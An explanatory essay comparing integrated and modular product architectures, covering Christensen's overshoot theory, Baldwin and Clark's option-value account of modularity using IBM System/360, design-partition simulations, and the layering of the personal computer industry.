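# Integrated versus modular product architectures over a technology's life cycle

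## Integrated and modular designs, and the claim about when each wins

Product architecture is the way designers divide a product's functions among its parts and connect those parts. In a modular architecture, people can make and change the parts separately, as long as they follow fixed rules about how the parts fit and work together. In an integrated architecture, also called interdependent or integral, nobody can design one part well without knowing the design of the others. Both kinds of product succeed, often at the same time in the same industry.

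Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School and the author of *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), argued with his co-authors in lectures, papers and a later book that integrated designs win while a product is not yet good enough for its buyers, and that modular designs win once it is more than good enough. In a *BusinessWeek* interview quoted in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, he said that in the early stages of an industry "a proprietary solution is almost always the right solution". Standards come later, when the technology has matured. He saw the same sequence in aircraft, software and medical devices. The question has since come up for AI, where a single agent that handles many kinds of task competes with separate services that users can combine.

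### Parts, interfaces and firms

Christensen built on an existing vocabulary. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, defined a product's architecture as the arrangement of its functions, the assignment of those functions to physical parts, and the specification of the interfaces between parts that interact. An interface is where two parts meet, and it includes the rules for how they fit and work together.

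Ulrich's example is a cargo trailer, which must connect to the vehicle, keep the weather off the cargo, reduce air drag, support the load, cushion the ride and pass the weight to the road. In the modular version, each of these six jobs has its own part, such as a hitch to make the connection, a box to keep out the rain and a bed to carry the load. The integrated version has a body in two halves, with slots cut into them. The strip of material between two slots bends like a leaf spring. The cargo hangs by straps from the springs in the upper half, and the axle attaches to the spring in the lower half. The body therefore serves as shelter, structure and suspension. This can save material, but an owner who wants a stiffer suspension needs a new body.

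Modularity depends on the interfaces between parts as well as on how the jobs are divided among them. If the trailer's box has a slot that grips the edge of the bed, a thicker bed for heavier loads requires a new box. Ulrich calls such an interface coupled. If the box bolts onto the top of the bed instead, the bed can be made thicker without changing the box. Coupling is a matter of degree, and Ulrich remarks that raising the working temperature of one part by 1,000°C will require changes to nearly any neighbouring part. In judging whether a design is modular, only changes that somebody might want to make count.

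The Christensen Institute, the research institute that Christensen founded, now uses definitions close to Ulrich's but puts more emphasis on who makes the parts. According to its *Modularity Theory*, an architecture is modular when its rules are so complete that it does not matter who makes the parts. This mention of makers tends to lead to confusion between modularity, which is a property of a product's design, and how far a firm is vertically integrated, meaning that it carries out several successive stages of production itself. A company can make a thoroughly modular product entirely in its own factories, and Ulrich notes that manufacturers sometimes adopt common interfaces within their own product line that follow no outside standard.

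Christensen's theory connects the two facts through coordination. When parts depend on each other in unpredictable ways, one organization has to develop them together. Christensen's example is the early mainframe computer. No independent supplier of memory or operating systems could have existed, because the design of each subsystem depended on all the others. Once the interfaces are fixed, specialist firms can each develop a part, but a modular design doesn't force an industry to split up. The theory thus contains one claim about designs and another about firms, and an industry could support the first while contradicting the second.

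### The two lines

Christensen usually explained the theory with a graph of performance against time. One line, which rises gently, shows how much performance the median customer in a market can use. Other customers fall above and below that line, from people who are satisfied with very little to people who are never content with even the best product on sale.

A second, steeper line represents the performance that suppliers deliver. In *The Opportunity and Threat of Disruptive Technologies*, Christensen (2002) argued that it is steeper because companies can almost always innovate faster than people can change their lives to use the innovations. Firms also have a reason to keep improving their products, since the most demanding customers bring the best margins. Christensen recalled that early users of word processors had to stop typing and wait for the Intel chip to catch up. By the early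 2000s, Intel's chips far exceeded what ordinary office work required. He called this overshoot, meaning performance beyond what a given group of customers can use or will pay for.

A standard interface can limit a product's performance. In a talk to the Open Source Business Conference in March 2004, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago*, Christensen said that a standard takes so many "degrees of freedom" away from engineers that they have to back off from the frontier of what is possible. Suppose a product's performance depends on the design of part A, the design of part B and the interface between them. A team that controls all three can pick the best combination, while a team that has to accept a standard interface can pick only among the combinations that contain it. The second team's best design can at most equal the first team's, and only if the standard happens to be ideal. Even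 then, new technology may soon make some other interface better.

Before the lines cross, every product falls short of what buyers need, so they choose the one that performs best, and a maker who gives up performance to follow a standard loses sales. After the lines cross, this loss of performance matters little, because buyers were not going to use what the maker gives up. They will no longer pay extra for more performance, but they will pay for other improvements. *The Future of the Microprocessor Business*, a 2002 IEEE Spectrum article by Michael Bass of Hewlett-Packard and Christensen, lists reliability, ease of use, quick delivery and a product tailored to the buyer's needs. Modular designs do well on several of these. An assembler can mix components to suit each customer and upgrade one of them without redesigning the rest. Price competition among specialist suppliers can also lower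 the cost of each component.

Bass and Christensen thought that microprocessors had reached this point. Windows XP, then Microsoft's newest operating system, ran well on a Pentium III, a chip about half as fast as the Pentium 4 that Intel was selling. Tensilica, a small company that sold customizable processor designs, said it could create a new processor core and test it in simulation within two weeks. Most chip factories could take as long as ten weeks just to make a chip. Bass and Christensen expected customized chips to take over in cameras, music players and similar devices, and then to move gradually up into PCs over a period of years.

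One of the weaker steps in this argument is the comparison between free and constrained designers, which assumes that both work with the same knowledge and parts. A fixed interface also lets many firms try to improve a part at once, and the assembler can choose the best result. If those attempts succeed often enough, a modular product could overtake an integrated one on performance long before performance overshoots what customers need.

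Modularity is also less closely linked to speed than Christensen made it sound. The clothing retailer Zara designs, makes and ships new garments within weeks because it keeps customer research, design and small-batch production closely tied. The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, a guide from an industry standards consortium, presents Zara as a success for integration. So integration can also win when companies compete on speed, at least where delays arise in the handovers between stages.

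### What a workable interface requires

When a product overshoots what customers need, its maker can accept the lower performance of a modular design. Christensen and Michael Raynor, his co-author on *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), also set three conditions for modularity to be feasible.

1. The interface must be specifiable. People on both sides have to know which attributes of a part matter to the whole system and which do not.
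2. It must be verifiable. They have to be able to measure those attributes, so that they can check whether a part meets the specification.
3. It must be predictable. No dependency may run across the interface that people on either side cannot foresee.

The makers of the trailer's box and bed have to know that the position of the bolt holes matters and the colour of the paint does not. They need a way to test how much force the joint will bear. They also need good grounds for believing that any box that passes the tests will work, without problems such as making the trailer sway at speed for a reason nobody specified.

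The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, as Christensen had learned at an advanced ceramics company he helped to found in the 1980s. A European carmaker asked the company for piston pins made of silicon nitride, because calculations showed that a lighter moving part would make the engine much more efficient. The company moulded the pins to the carmaker's specifications, but the test engine shook uncontrollably. Over the years, the carmaker's engineers had distributed mass elsewhere in the engine to balance the weight of the steel pins. A pin's weight was easy to specify and measure, but no one had foreseen how much of the engine depended on it. As Christensen told the story, the company survived by finding uses, far from the leading edge of technology, in which its parts could almost be plugged in.

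Unpredictability can also come from outside the product. The Christensen Institute's *What is Modularity Theory?* (2025) gives the example of the firm that introduced Indomie instant noodles to Nigeria in 1988. Because it could not rely on the country's infrastructure, the firm had to secure its own energy, set up a transport network and train its staff. It became vertically integrated and has done very well, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the noodles. Anyone who counts integrated winners as support for Christensen's main claim has to exclude such cases first. The conditions also complicate the claim in the opposite case, since a product may exceed what its buyers need and still stay integrated for years because nobody can yet specify what its interfaces require.

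The Open Group's guide raises a more basic objection, taken from the researcher Stefano Miraglia. In this view, modularity is the independence of the parts and integrality is the consistency with which they behave as a whole, so a system can have a great deal of both. The guide's example is Vente-privée, a French company that runs short online sales of surplus branded goods. Its delivery service could connect to its sales service through a standard software interface, but the two would remain indirectly coupled because the way the company sells determines what its logistics have to do. The objection is fair against anyone who places whole products on a single scale from integrated to modular. It weakens Christensen's version less, because that version concerns particular interfaces. At Vente-privée, the specification leaves out a dependency that matters, so the interface is less modular than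 it appears.

Many products mix integrated and modular design because the choice can be made separately at each interface. In advice to makers of educational software, the Christensen Institute recommends integrating the parts that define performance and keeping the design modular wherever modular connections are already more than good enough. What counts as performance depends on the use. For example, the institute prefers Apple Maps for a driver, who needs convenience, and Google Maps for a walker who cares more about accurate information.

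### A worked example

In the 2004 talk, Christensen said that chipmakers fitted 60% more transistors onto a given area of silicon each year, while circuit designers used only 20% more. He and Bass had given the same figures two years earlier, taking them from the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, an industry planning document. The figures show how trends with different growth rates diverge, but they are poor evidence about buyers. The 20% reflects a limit on supply, namely how many transistors design teams had the time and money to use, and doesn't measure how much computing a PC owner could use.

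Suppose nonetheless that supply grows by 60% a year and usable demand by 20%, and that products start with a third of the performance the median buyer needs. The ratio of supply to need grows each year by a factor of 1.6/1.2, or 4/3. Supply meets the median buyer's need after t years, where (4/3)^t = 3, so t = ln 3 / ln(4/3), or about 3.8 years. A buyer who needs three times as much starts with a ninth of the necessary performance. For that buyer, (4/3)^t has to reach 9, which takes twice as long, about 7.6 years. The table sets the median buyer's initial need at 100.

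| Year | Performance supplied | Median buyer's need | Demanding buyer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 85 | 144 | 432 |
| 4 | 218 | 207 | 622 |
| 6 | 559 | 299 | 896 |
| 8 | 1,432 | 430 | 1,290 |

These figures describe the best product that anyone can make, which on Christensen's account is an integrated one. If a modular design performs 30% worse, a number chosen only for illustration, it delivers about 153 in year 4, when the median buyer needs 207, and becomes adequate for that buyer only after about 5.1 years. This is why the theory refers to products that are *more than* good enough. With a 30% penalty, the integrated product has to reach about 1.4 times the buyer's need before a modular one is adequate, and a larger penalty delays the switch further.

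The date is even more sensitive to how fast demand grows. If usable demand grew by 40% a year, supply would take about 8.2 years to reach the median buyer instead of 3.8, and at 60% it would never catch up. The forecast depends on Christensen's generalization that technology "almost always" outruns what customers can use.

The table also shows that a market has no single moment of transition. In year 6 the median buyer can do well with a modular product, while even the best integrated one falls short for the demanding buyer, so the two designs should coexist in different tiers. Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002), in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, reached the corresponding conclusion about firms. They argued that vertical integration gives the greatest advantage in tiers where products underserve customers, and tends to be a handicap where products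 overserve them. In a market that has grown large, integrated firms will often dominate the most demanding tiers, while firms that each supply one layer will often dominate the less demanding ones. They deduced this from a model, and the paper does not show that industries behave that way.

### A different claim: disruption

Christensen is better known for his theory of disruption, which also starts from overshoot and is easily confused with the theory of modularity. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, give it three components. Technology improves faster than customers' demands. Most innovations improve a product in ways that mainstream customers already value, while a few disruptive ones start out worse by those measures but are cheaper, smaller or more convenient. Established firms neglect the disruptive ones because their existing customers and their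 ways of making a profit steer investment elsewhere. This theory, which Christensen first drew from the history of disk drives, is about which firms win, while the theory of modularity is about which designs win. Steel, one of his favourite examples, can support the theory of disruption but is no evidence about modular design, because a steel bar has no interfaces to standardize. Mini-mills, which melt scrap at a cost about 20% below that of the big integrated mills, had taken over the American market for concrete reinforcing bar by about 1975 and had driven U.S. Steel out of structural beams by 1992. Danco, in *Disruption Theory is Real, but Wrong*, also treats the two theories as separate and applies the criticism in the title only to disruption.

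### Four predictions

In its recent material, the Christensen Institute makes a milder claim about modularity, that a firm's choice of architecture only predicts how quickly customers will adopt a product and does not determine whether they will. That would be compatible with almost any winner. The original claim is easier to disprove, and it leads to four predictions that can succeed or fail separately.

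1. Modular designs should take over after overshoot and not before it. Testing this requires some sign of overshoot other than the takeover itself, such as buyers who stop paying more for better performance. Anyone who infers overshoot from the success of modular products has assumed the conclusion.
2. Integrated and modular designs should coexist by tier, with integrated ones lasting longest among the most demanding buyers. An integrated product that holds on among easily satisfied buyers would count against the theory, unless one of the three conditions explains it.
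3. Profit should move. Windley (2004), in *OSBC2004*, a set of notes on the conference talk, records Christensen's rule that attractive profits arise where firms integrate components in non-standard ways. When a product becomes modular, its assembler should lose profit to the makers of whichever parts still limit performance.
4. The sequence should run backwards when performance falls short again. If a new use tripled the median buyer's needs in year 5 of the example, that buyer would be in the position of the demanding one, underserved until year 7.6, and integrated designs should regain their advantage in the meantime.

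## IBM System/360: how fixed interfaces made the parts of a computer replaceable

Christensen used the early mainframe as his example of a product that one organization had to design as a whole. In 1964, however, IBM announced System/360, a family of mainframes whose parts separate teams had designed to common rules. IBM's reasons had little to do with computers being better than customers needed. *Design Rules* (2000), by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, draws on the case for a different theory of modularity, in which the main benefit is that designers can run more experiments and keep only the successful ones.

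### From incompatible machines to one family

Before System/360, IBM sold several lines of computers, some for science and others for accounting, that could not run each other's programs. Baldwin and Clark wrote that "each new computer system had to be designed from the ground up" (quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000). Customers who outgrew one machine had to rewrite their software for the next, and many put off upgrading. The problem got worse as software's share of the value of a computer system grew, from 8% in the early days to about 40% in the 1960s, according to an estimate cited in Langlois's *Organizing the Electronic Century* (2007).

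IBM decided to replace these lines with a single family. According to The Innovation Show, which interviewed Baldwin and Clark, the company shut a group of engineers in a Connecticut motel to write the rules. The most important rule was that every processor in the family had to accept the same instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, so that a program written for a small machine would run on a larger one without changes. IBM also standardized the connections through which disk drives, tape drives and printers exchanged signals with the processor. Each processor team could then decide how its circuits would carry out the commands, and a disk drive team could change the drive's internal design as long as the drive still followed the rules for the connection.

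The decision put the whole company at risk because the new family would make IBM's existing products obsolete. *Fortune* magazine estimated the cost at about $5 billion.

The standard connections also made it easy for other firms to sell "plug-compatible" devices, which attached to IBM's computers at the points IBM had designed for its own equipment. In a retrospective on the book, Baldwin explains that these interfaces were too simple to patent, so IBM could not block the attachments and could only sue afterwards. The courts mostly sided with IBM, but by then the newcomers were well established and customers expected open interfaces. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. Together, the new firms had become worth more than IBM.

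Baldwin and Clark argued that the new architecture caused this change in the industry. Baldwin now accepts the criticism that they inferred a cause from the order of events in a single case. Still, the plug-compatible firms entered at IBM's own connection points, which shows how the design made their entry possible, though not that the industry had to break up. Langlois reports Baldwin's view that IBM never understood how much the options in its design were worth, and that it would have created more value by opening the architecture while keeping control of the parts that limited the whole system.

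### Visible rules and hidden modules

Baldwin and Clark use the term "design rules" for the decisions that IBM fixed in advance. These rules are visible, meaning that every designer has to know and obey them. The instruction set was a visible rule, since changing it would have meant changing the processors and the software. Choices inside a hidden module, such as the motor in a disk drive, do not affect anyone working on another module.

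They used six operations to describe how modular designs evolve. Gamba and Fusari (2009) define the operations briefly in *Valuing modularity as a real option*. The historical examples below come from Baldwin.

- Splitting divides an interdependent design into modules, as IBM did with System/360.
- Substituting replaces one module with another, as a customer did by attaching another firm's disk drive to an IBM computer.
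- Augmenting adds a module that does something new. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, did this for personal computers.
- Excluding leaves modules out to make a minimal system that users can extend later. The Digital Equipment Corporation designed computers this way.
- Inverting takes a function that several modules each perform for themselves and turns it into a shared module with its own visible rules. An operating system that handles printing for every program is an example.
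- Porting makes a module work in more than one system. Programmers could move the operating system Unix between different makes of computer because its authors had written it in the language C.

Only splitting and inverting create new design rules within a system. The other operations mostly use rules that already exist, which is why so many firms could carry them out without asking IBM.

### What the right to redesign is worth

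Suppose a firm redesigns a whole computer. Let X be the value of the new design minus the value of the old one, and suppose that X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The redesign is as likely to be worse as better, but the firm can throw away a bad one. In financial terms it holds an option, a right to use the new design with no obligation to do so. It gains X when X is positive and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is

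E[max(X, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ x · (1/(s√(2π))) · e^(−x²/(2s²)) dx = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

Half of all redesigns end up in the bin, and the other half bring an average improvement of about 0.8s.

Now split the computer into n independent modules of equal size, keeping the total variance at s². Variances of independent quantities add up, so each module has a variance of s²/n and a standard deviation of s/√n. The option to redesign one module is worth 0.4s/√n, and all n of them together are worth

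n × 0.4s/√n = 0.4s√n.

With 25 modules, the options are worth five times as much as the option to redesign the whole system. If s is 100, they are worth 200 and the whole-system option is worth 40.

Modularity adds value by letting a firm accept good changes without the bad ones. Suppose a new disk drive would add 30 to the value of the computer and a new memory would take away 20. A firm that redesigns both as one unit has to accept them together, for a gain of 10, while a firm with separate modules can keep the new drive and the old memory and gain 30. If the two redesigns always succeeded or failed together, the firm would keep both or neither, and separate modules would give it no advantage. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, find no reason to split a system when its modules are perfectly correlated and equally risky, unless the modules are cheaper or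 more valuable for some other reason.

Uncertainty raises the value of a design only because the firm can discard failures. By contrast, on a production line where every step is essential, more random variation in any one step tends to lower the expected output of the whole line because the slowest step sets the pace, as Baldwin (2017) shows in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*.

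A firm can also try several designs for each module and keep the best. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, write Q(k) for the expected value of the best of k parallel attempts. Measured in standard deviations, Q is about 0.40 for one attempt, 0.68 for two, 1.17 for five and 1.97 for 25, if the old design remains available as a fallback. For n modules, the options on the whole system are worth s√n × Q(k). With 25 attempts at each of 25 modules and s at 100, they are worth about 983, roughly 25 times the value of a single redesign of the whole system.

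Baldwin recalls that modular designs had an advantage of this size, 25 times or more, in a thought experiment based on System/360, and concludes that in direct competition "the integral system would not stand a chance". But a factor of 25 is misleading if the modular firm spent 25 times as much. If redesigning a module costs a twenty-fifth as much as redesigning the whole computer, 25 attempts at every module cost the same as 25 complete redesigns. An integrated firm that paid for 25 redesigns and kept the best would gain 197 instead of 40, and the modular advantage would fall back to a factor of five. The modular firm could do somewhat better by concentrating its attempts on the most promising modules.

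### When splitting stops paying

A firm has to subtract the costs of a modular design from the value of the options. The costs come from working out the design rules, running the experiments and testing whether the modules work together. Gamba and Fusari assume that the cost of the rules usually rises with the number of modules, and that it is zero for a system that isn't divided into modules.

Suppose s is 100 and the firm makes one attempt per module. Redesigning every module once costs about as much as redesigning the whole system once, so the cost of experiments does not affect the comparison. If rules and testing cost 4 per module, the figures are as follows.

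| Modules | Value of the options | Rules and testing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 9 | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| 25 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 49 | 280 | 196 | 84 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The value of the options grows with the square root of the number of modules, while the costs grow at least in proportion to it. One more module adds about 0.2s/√n in value. This falls to 4, the cost of adding a module, when n reaches 25, so 25 is the best number. With more than 78 modules, the firm would do better not to divide the computer at all. Twenty-five modules form 300 pairs, and if testing each pair together costs another 0.2, the best number falls to 11.

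Modules also differ in how much they are worth redesigning. According to *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), this depends on the module's technical potential (their term for s), the cost of an experiment, and the module's visibility. A new version of a highly visible module may force changes in all the modules that depend on it, so the firm should replace such a module less often.

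### Rules written too early

The calculation assumes that designers already know all the dependencies among the parts, which they learn through research and earlier designs. Pil and Cohen, in *Modularity*, add that a firm must keep its interfaces for a long time, which is why advice on modular design tends to favour products the firm understands well. They also warn that competitors can copy modular products more easily, because it is clearer which part produces which result.

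Some products are also harder to divide into modules than others. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2005) argues that designers of electronic chips can choose their modules much more freely than designers of high-power mechanical products can.

Dividing a design into modules can go wrong even in chips, as it did with Intel's Itanium in the 1990s. According to a press account quoted in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004), as many as 500 people worked in separate groups on different modules. When the team first put the modules together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Switching to a new manufacturing process solved that problem, but then changes meant to speed up slow signals in one module disrupted the timing in others, and engineers across the project had to redo their work.

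In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon had given a reason to expect such trouble. Most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts affect each other strongly within a subsystem but only weakly across subsystems. Few systems are free of these weak effects, which are easy to overlook when drawing boundaries.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated what happens when designers draw the boundaries between modules in the wrong places. Each design consisted of 30 yes-or-no decisions, which really belonged to five modules with a few links between them. Each decision's contribution to performance was a random number between 0 and 1 that depended on that decision and the ones linked to it. Overall performance was the average of the 30 contributions, so a random design scored about 0.5.

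The simulated designers did not know the true structure and worked with one to 30 modules of equal size. In every period, each module's team considered reversing one randomly chosen decision and did so if that would improve its own module. Ethiraj and Levinthal averaged the results over 100 runs.

After 100 periods, designs with the correct five modules scored 0.680. Designs with a single module scored 0.663 and were still improving slowly, because the team could try only one change per period. Designs with 30 modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Each team kept making changes that helped its own decision but harmed others, and the other teams' responses then undid the benefit. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as those with five, so small errors in the number of modules mattered little.

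The researchers then let firms copy modules from each other. When copying was the only way to improve, too many modules did less harm than too few, because a firm that copied a large module copied its bad decisions along with the good ones. When firms both copied and made their own changes, too many modules again did more harm. Performance fell by 0.0075 for each module above five and by 0.0059 for each module below five. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure of the structure should err towards integration.

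The difference per module is small, and the simulation favours integration by assuming that a team responsible for the whole design learns immediately, and at no cost, how a change affects overall performance. A real computer maker might have to build and test an entire machine to find that out. The warning against dividing a design into too many modules is more convincing, because the 30-module designs did badly even though the simulation assigned no cost to rules and testing.

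### What the book left out

In her retrospective, Baldwin acknowledges that engineers and managers made little use of the theory. The book recommended finding a real product's modules with a matrix that lists every design task and shows which tasks depend on which others. Filling it in means interviewing the people who do the work, and few companies thought the result worth the expense. The method also works only for a process that already exists, so it is little help in inventing a new kind of product.

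She calls the six operations "a bust" as a general theory of how designs evolve. People usually change several parts of a system together, and one change may be worthless without another, so valuing each step separately often makes no sense.

The most serious problem with the option calculation is that nobody can measure s. A trader can use a share's price history to estimate how much the price varies, but most designs have no such record. Practitioners kept asking Baldwin where to get the number, and after avoiding the question for 15 years she concluded that for many technologies there is no reliable way to estimate it. A set of separate options is still worth at least as much as one option on the whole set, whatever the probabilities, but the factors of five and 25 can't be treated as measurements of any real computer. In *The structure and value of modularity in software design*, Sullivan,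 Griswold and colleagues applied the model to alternative designs for a small indexing program. Their results agreed with the conclusions that the computer scientist David Parnas had already reached about the same designs, which mildly supports using the model to rank designs.

The book also assumed that the boundaries between firms follow the boundaries between modules. Baldwin and a colleague later reviewed 142 cases and found this pattern in about two-thirds of them. In some of the exceptions, firms worked closely together within a single module without any loss.

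### Experiments or surplus performance

Under Baldwin and Clark's theory, buyers have a reason to accept the lower performance of a standard interface before overshoot, when Christensen expected them to refuse it. In the example with s at 100, the best modular design had a net value of 100, against 40 for the integrated one. The standard could therefore reduce the modular computer's value by up to 60 before the integrated one became the better choice. If s were only 50, the best number of modules would fall to about six, and the modular design would have a net value of 25 against 20, a margin of only 5.

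Modularity is therefore most valuable when much remains to be discovered about how to improve the parts. This is often early in a product's life, when Christensen expected integrated designs to win. Both theories predict integrated designs at the very beginning, when nobody understands the dependencies well enough to write rules, but they conflict over the period after engineers have understood them and before performance exceeds what buyers need. Baldwin and Clark's argument implies that firms have less reason to split a design further late in a technology's life, when more experiments bring little improvement, though firms may still want to experiment with versions for particular customers.

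System/360 seems to belong to that disputed period. Customers put off buying bigger computers because of the cost of rewriting their software, and IBM designed the compatible family so that they could move up to larger machines. Their delay could be mistaken for a sign that they already had all the performance they could use. No one has measured how much computing the buyers of 1964 could have used, so the case cannot rule out overshoot, but it shows that a firm can have a strong reason to adopt a modular design without overshoot.

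The theories also differ about what happens if buyers' needs suddenly increase. Christensen expected integrated designs to regain their advantage whenever performance falls short again. On Baldwin and Clark's account, a performance shortfall makes better parts more valuable, which gives firms more reason to experiment with modules. Integration should then return only if meeting the new need creates dependencies that the existing rules do not cover.

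## The personal computer: how the industry split into layers and where the profit went

In the 1970s, customers usually bought a whole computer system from one company. Firms such as IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Sperry Univac and Wang designed the hardware, wrote the operating system and sold the system through their own salespeople. By 2000, no such company remained among the industry's largest. Some firms made chips, others assembled computers or wrote software, and buyers combined their products. Langlois calls this change "de-verticalization".

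Christensen attributed the industry's split into layers to overshoot. He argued that once PCs were more than good enough, modular designs won and specialist firms took over. The dates do not fit this explanation well, because the modular PC won its market while it was still too slow to keep up with its users' typing.

### From columns to layers

Andy Grove, then head of Intel, published a famous chart of the change in 1996. The version that Baldwin reproduces shows the old industry as a row of columns, one for each company, and the new industry as five horizontal layers: chips, computers, operating systems, application software, and sales and distribution. Grove thought that the parts of a vertical company's system worked together smoothly because it had designed them all. But customers who disliked one part could not replace it without abandoning the whole system, so they tended to stay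 with the same company for a long time. He admitted that he could not say exactly when the change had happened, or why.

IBM was by far the biggest integrated computer maker. The US Justice Department estimated that IBM took about 70% of the industry's annual revenue from general-purpose computers. *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (Wu, 2023) lists seven smaller competitors, nicknamed the "seven dwarfs". Univac customers generally bought everything from Univac, since different makers' machines did not work together.

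Baldwin and two colleagues traced the change through the stock-market value of the 14 largest firms.

| Year | IBM's rank by market value | Other leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | First, with more than half the industry's value | Hitachi, NEC, Hewlett-Packard and DEC, all vertically integrated, hold the next four places |
| 1990 | First, but much reduced | Microsoft is fifth and Intel sixth |
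| 1995 | Second | Microsoft is first and Intel third; specialist layers make up about three-quarters of the industry's value |
| 2000 | Fifth, and no longer vertically integrated | Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, is first |

Measured by market value, most of the industry's shift toward specialist firms came between 1990 and 1995. Market values reflect what investors expect as well as what firms earn, and the internet boom had inflated many valuations by 2000. Still, the modular PC clearly came first, and the industry's value moved to specialist firms about ten years later.

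### A computer made from other firms' parts

Personal computers were modular before IBM made one. The MITS Altair, which appeared on a magazine cover in January 1975, was little more than a microprocessor in a box, with switches and lights on the front and 256 bytes of memory. It had open slots for more memory and other devices. Within months, another firm was selling a copy, and the Altair's connections became a standard among hobbyists. Langlois argues that the hobbyists and the small firm that supplied them could not have produced a more capable integrated machine in a reasonable time.

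The Apple II also had slots, and Apple gave outside suppliers the technical details they needed to make cards for them. Apple's revenue rose from about $750,000 in the 1977 financial year to $335 million in 1981, as writers and small businesses bought the machine to run word processors and spreadsheets.

IBM decided in 1980 to enter the personal computer market in earnest. Bill Lowe, the first head of its PC team, said that anything at IBM took four years and 300 people, but he promised a product within a year. To save time, his team bought existing components. Intel supplied the 8088 processor, and Microsoft, then a tiny company, supplied an operating system it had acquired from another Seattle firm. According to Wu, IBM's own divisions made only the keyboard, the screen, the main circuit board and the BIOS, a built-in program that connects software to the hardware. Of these, only the BIOS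 was proprietary.

IBM launched the PC on 12 August 1981. Four months earlier, it had estimated it would sell 241,683 in five years. It later shipped 250,000 in one month, and by 1983 it had 26% of the market.

Competitors could buy the same processor from Intel, and IBM's contract left Microsoft free to sell them the operating system. They still needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's, so they worked out what the original did and wrote their own version. Columbia Data Products released the first compatible machine, or clone, in June 1982, and Compaq and many others followed. By 1986, IBM's competitors sold more than half of all IBM-compatible computers. In 1988, IBM's worldwide share of this market was 24.5%.

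IBM tried to regain control in April 1987 with the PS/2, a new line with a different internal connection system. IBM demanded licence fees from anyone who wanted to copy that system, and most of the market stayed with the old design. In late 2004, IBM agreed to sell its whole PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

### Was the modular PC too early?

In the 2004 talk transcribed by Asymco, Christensen said Apple's Macintosh was much better than IBM's machines, which "crashed a lot". He called the IBM design "prematurely modular". He said performance later became more than good enough, the industry switched to modular designs, and Apple became a niche player.

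The modular design was already winning when Christensen considered it premature. IBM had 26% of the market by 1983, and the Macintosh did not go on sale until January 1984. Den Hartigh, Ortt and colleagues (2015) date the battle between the Apple and IBM platforms to 1977–1986. In Christensen's story about users waiting for their word processor to catch up with their typing, the slow chip was Intel's 286, which IBM first used in a PC in 1984. If a PC was too slow for typing in the mid-1980s, overshoot cannot explain why so many people had already bought one.

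The best evidence of overshoot comes from the late 1990s, about 15 years after IBM launched its modular PC. Christensen said that Intel's share of processors for entry-level computers fell from 90% to 30% in 18 months, as buyers turned to much cheaper chips from AMD and Cyrix. This suggests that many buyers would no longer pay extra for Intel's performance, although some may have found the cheaper chips just as good.

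Christensen could answer that early buyers had low standards because they were comparing the PC with having no computer. He made a similar argument about disruption, noting that the first PCs delighted people who had never been able to compute for themselves. That explains why a poor machine could sell, but not why buyers preferred a modular machine to an integrated one that he considered better.

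Although Christensen was wrong about when the modular design would win, he was right that integrated products would last longest among the most demanding buyers. *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) reports that by the end of the 1980s the integrated Macintosh survived mainly in the offices of graphic designers, writers and publishers. Designers and publishers needed more from a computer's display than most office workers did.

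### Other reasons the PC won

IBM chose a modular design because it was in a hurry. Customers bought the machine for other reasons, although a slower project would have given Apple and others more time to establish their own standards.

Low prices help explain why the design lasted. Clones usually cost less than IBM's own machines, and competition among component makers pushed prices down further. Langlois reports that by the early 1980s, a $3,500 microcomputer could do the work of a $10,000 word-processing machine. But cloning cannot explain the PC's initial success, because IBM sold its early machines before clones were common.

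The advantage of shared software explains more of the timing. Buyers trusted IBM to be around for years, so they expected plenty of programs and add-on devices for its machine. As more people bought it, software companies had more reason to write for it. This effect would have been strong even if every PC had been too slow.

Slowness could even help the IBM standard. To make the popular programs Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet, and Microsoft Flight Simulator run faster, their programmers bypassed the official interfaces and used undocumented features of IBM's hardware. Christensen's theory would predict that programmers who needed more performance would break the modular rules in this way. But buyers did not turn to an integrated machine as a result. Because the programs ran only on clones that copied the IBM PC exactly, buyers used them to test whether a clone was fully compatible, and clone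 makers had to follow IBM's design even more closely.

West and Dedrick (1996), in *Competing through Standards*, describe NEC's PC-98 as the dominant standard in Japan in the 1980s. NEC used Intel processors and offered Microsoft's operating system, but its machines were incompatible with IBM's. Japanese office workers presumably needed roughly as much computing power as American ones, yet they settled on a different standard, controlled by a vertically integrated company. This suggests that the software already available for a machine mattered more than overshoot.

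Antitrust pressure may explain why IBM left so much of the PC to other companies. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969, asking a court to break it up, and dropped the case in 1982. IBM had decided in late 1968, on its lawyers' advice, to stop bundling software with its hardware, and in June 1969 it offered 17 programs separately. Wu argues that unbundling helped create the independent software industry on which the PC later relied. He accepts that speed was the main reason for the PC's open design, but points out that an exclusive contract with Microsoft would not have taken longer. He thinks fear of the courts may have made IBM reluctant to demand one.

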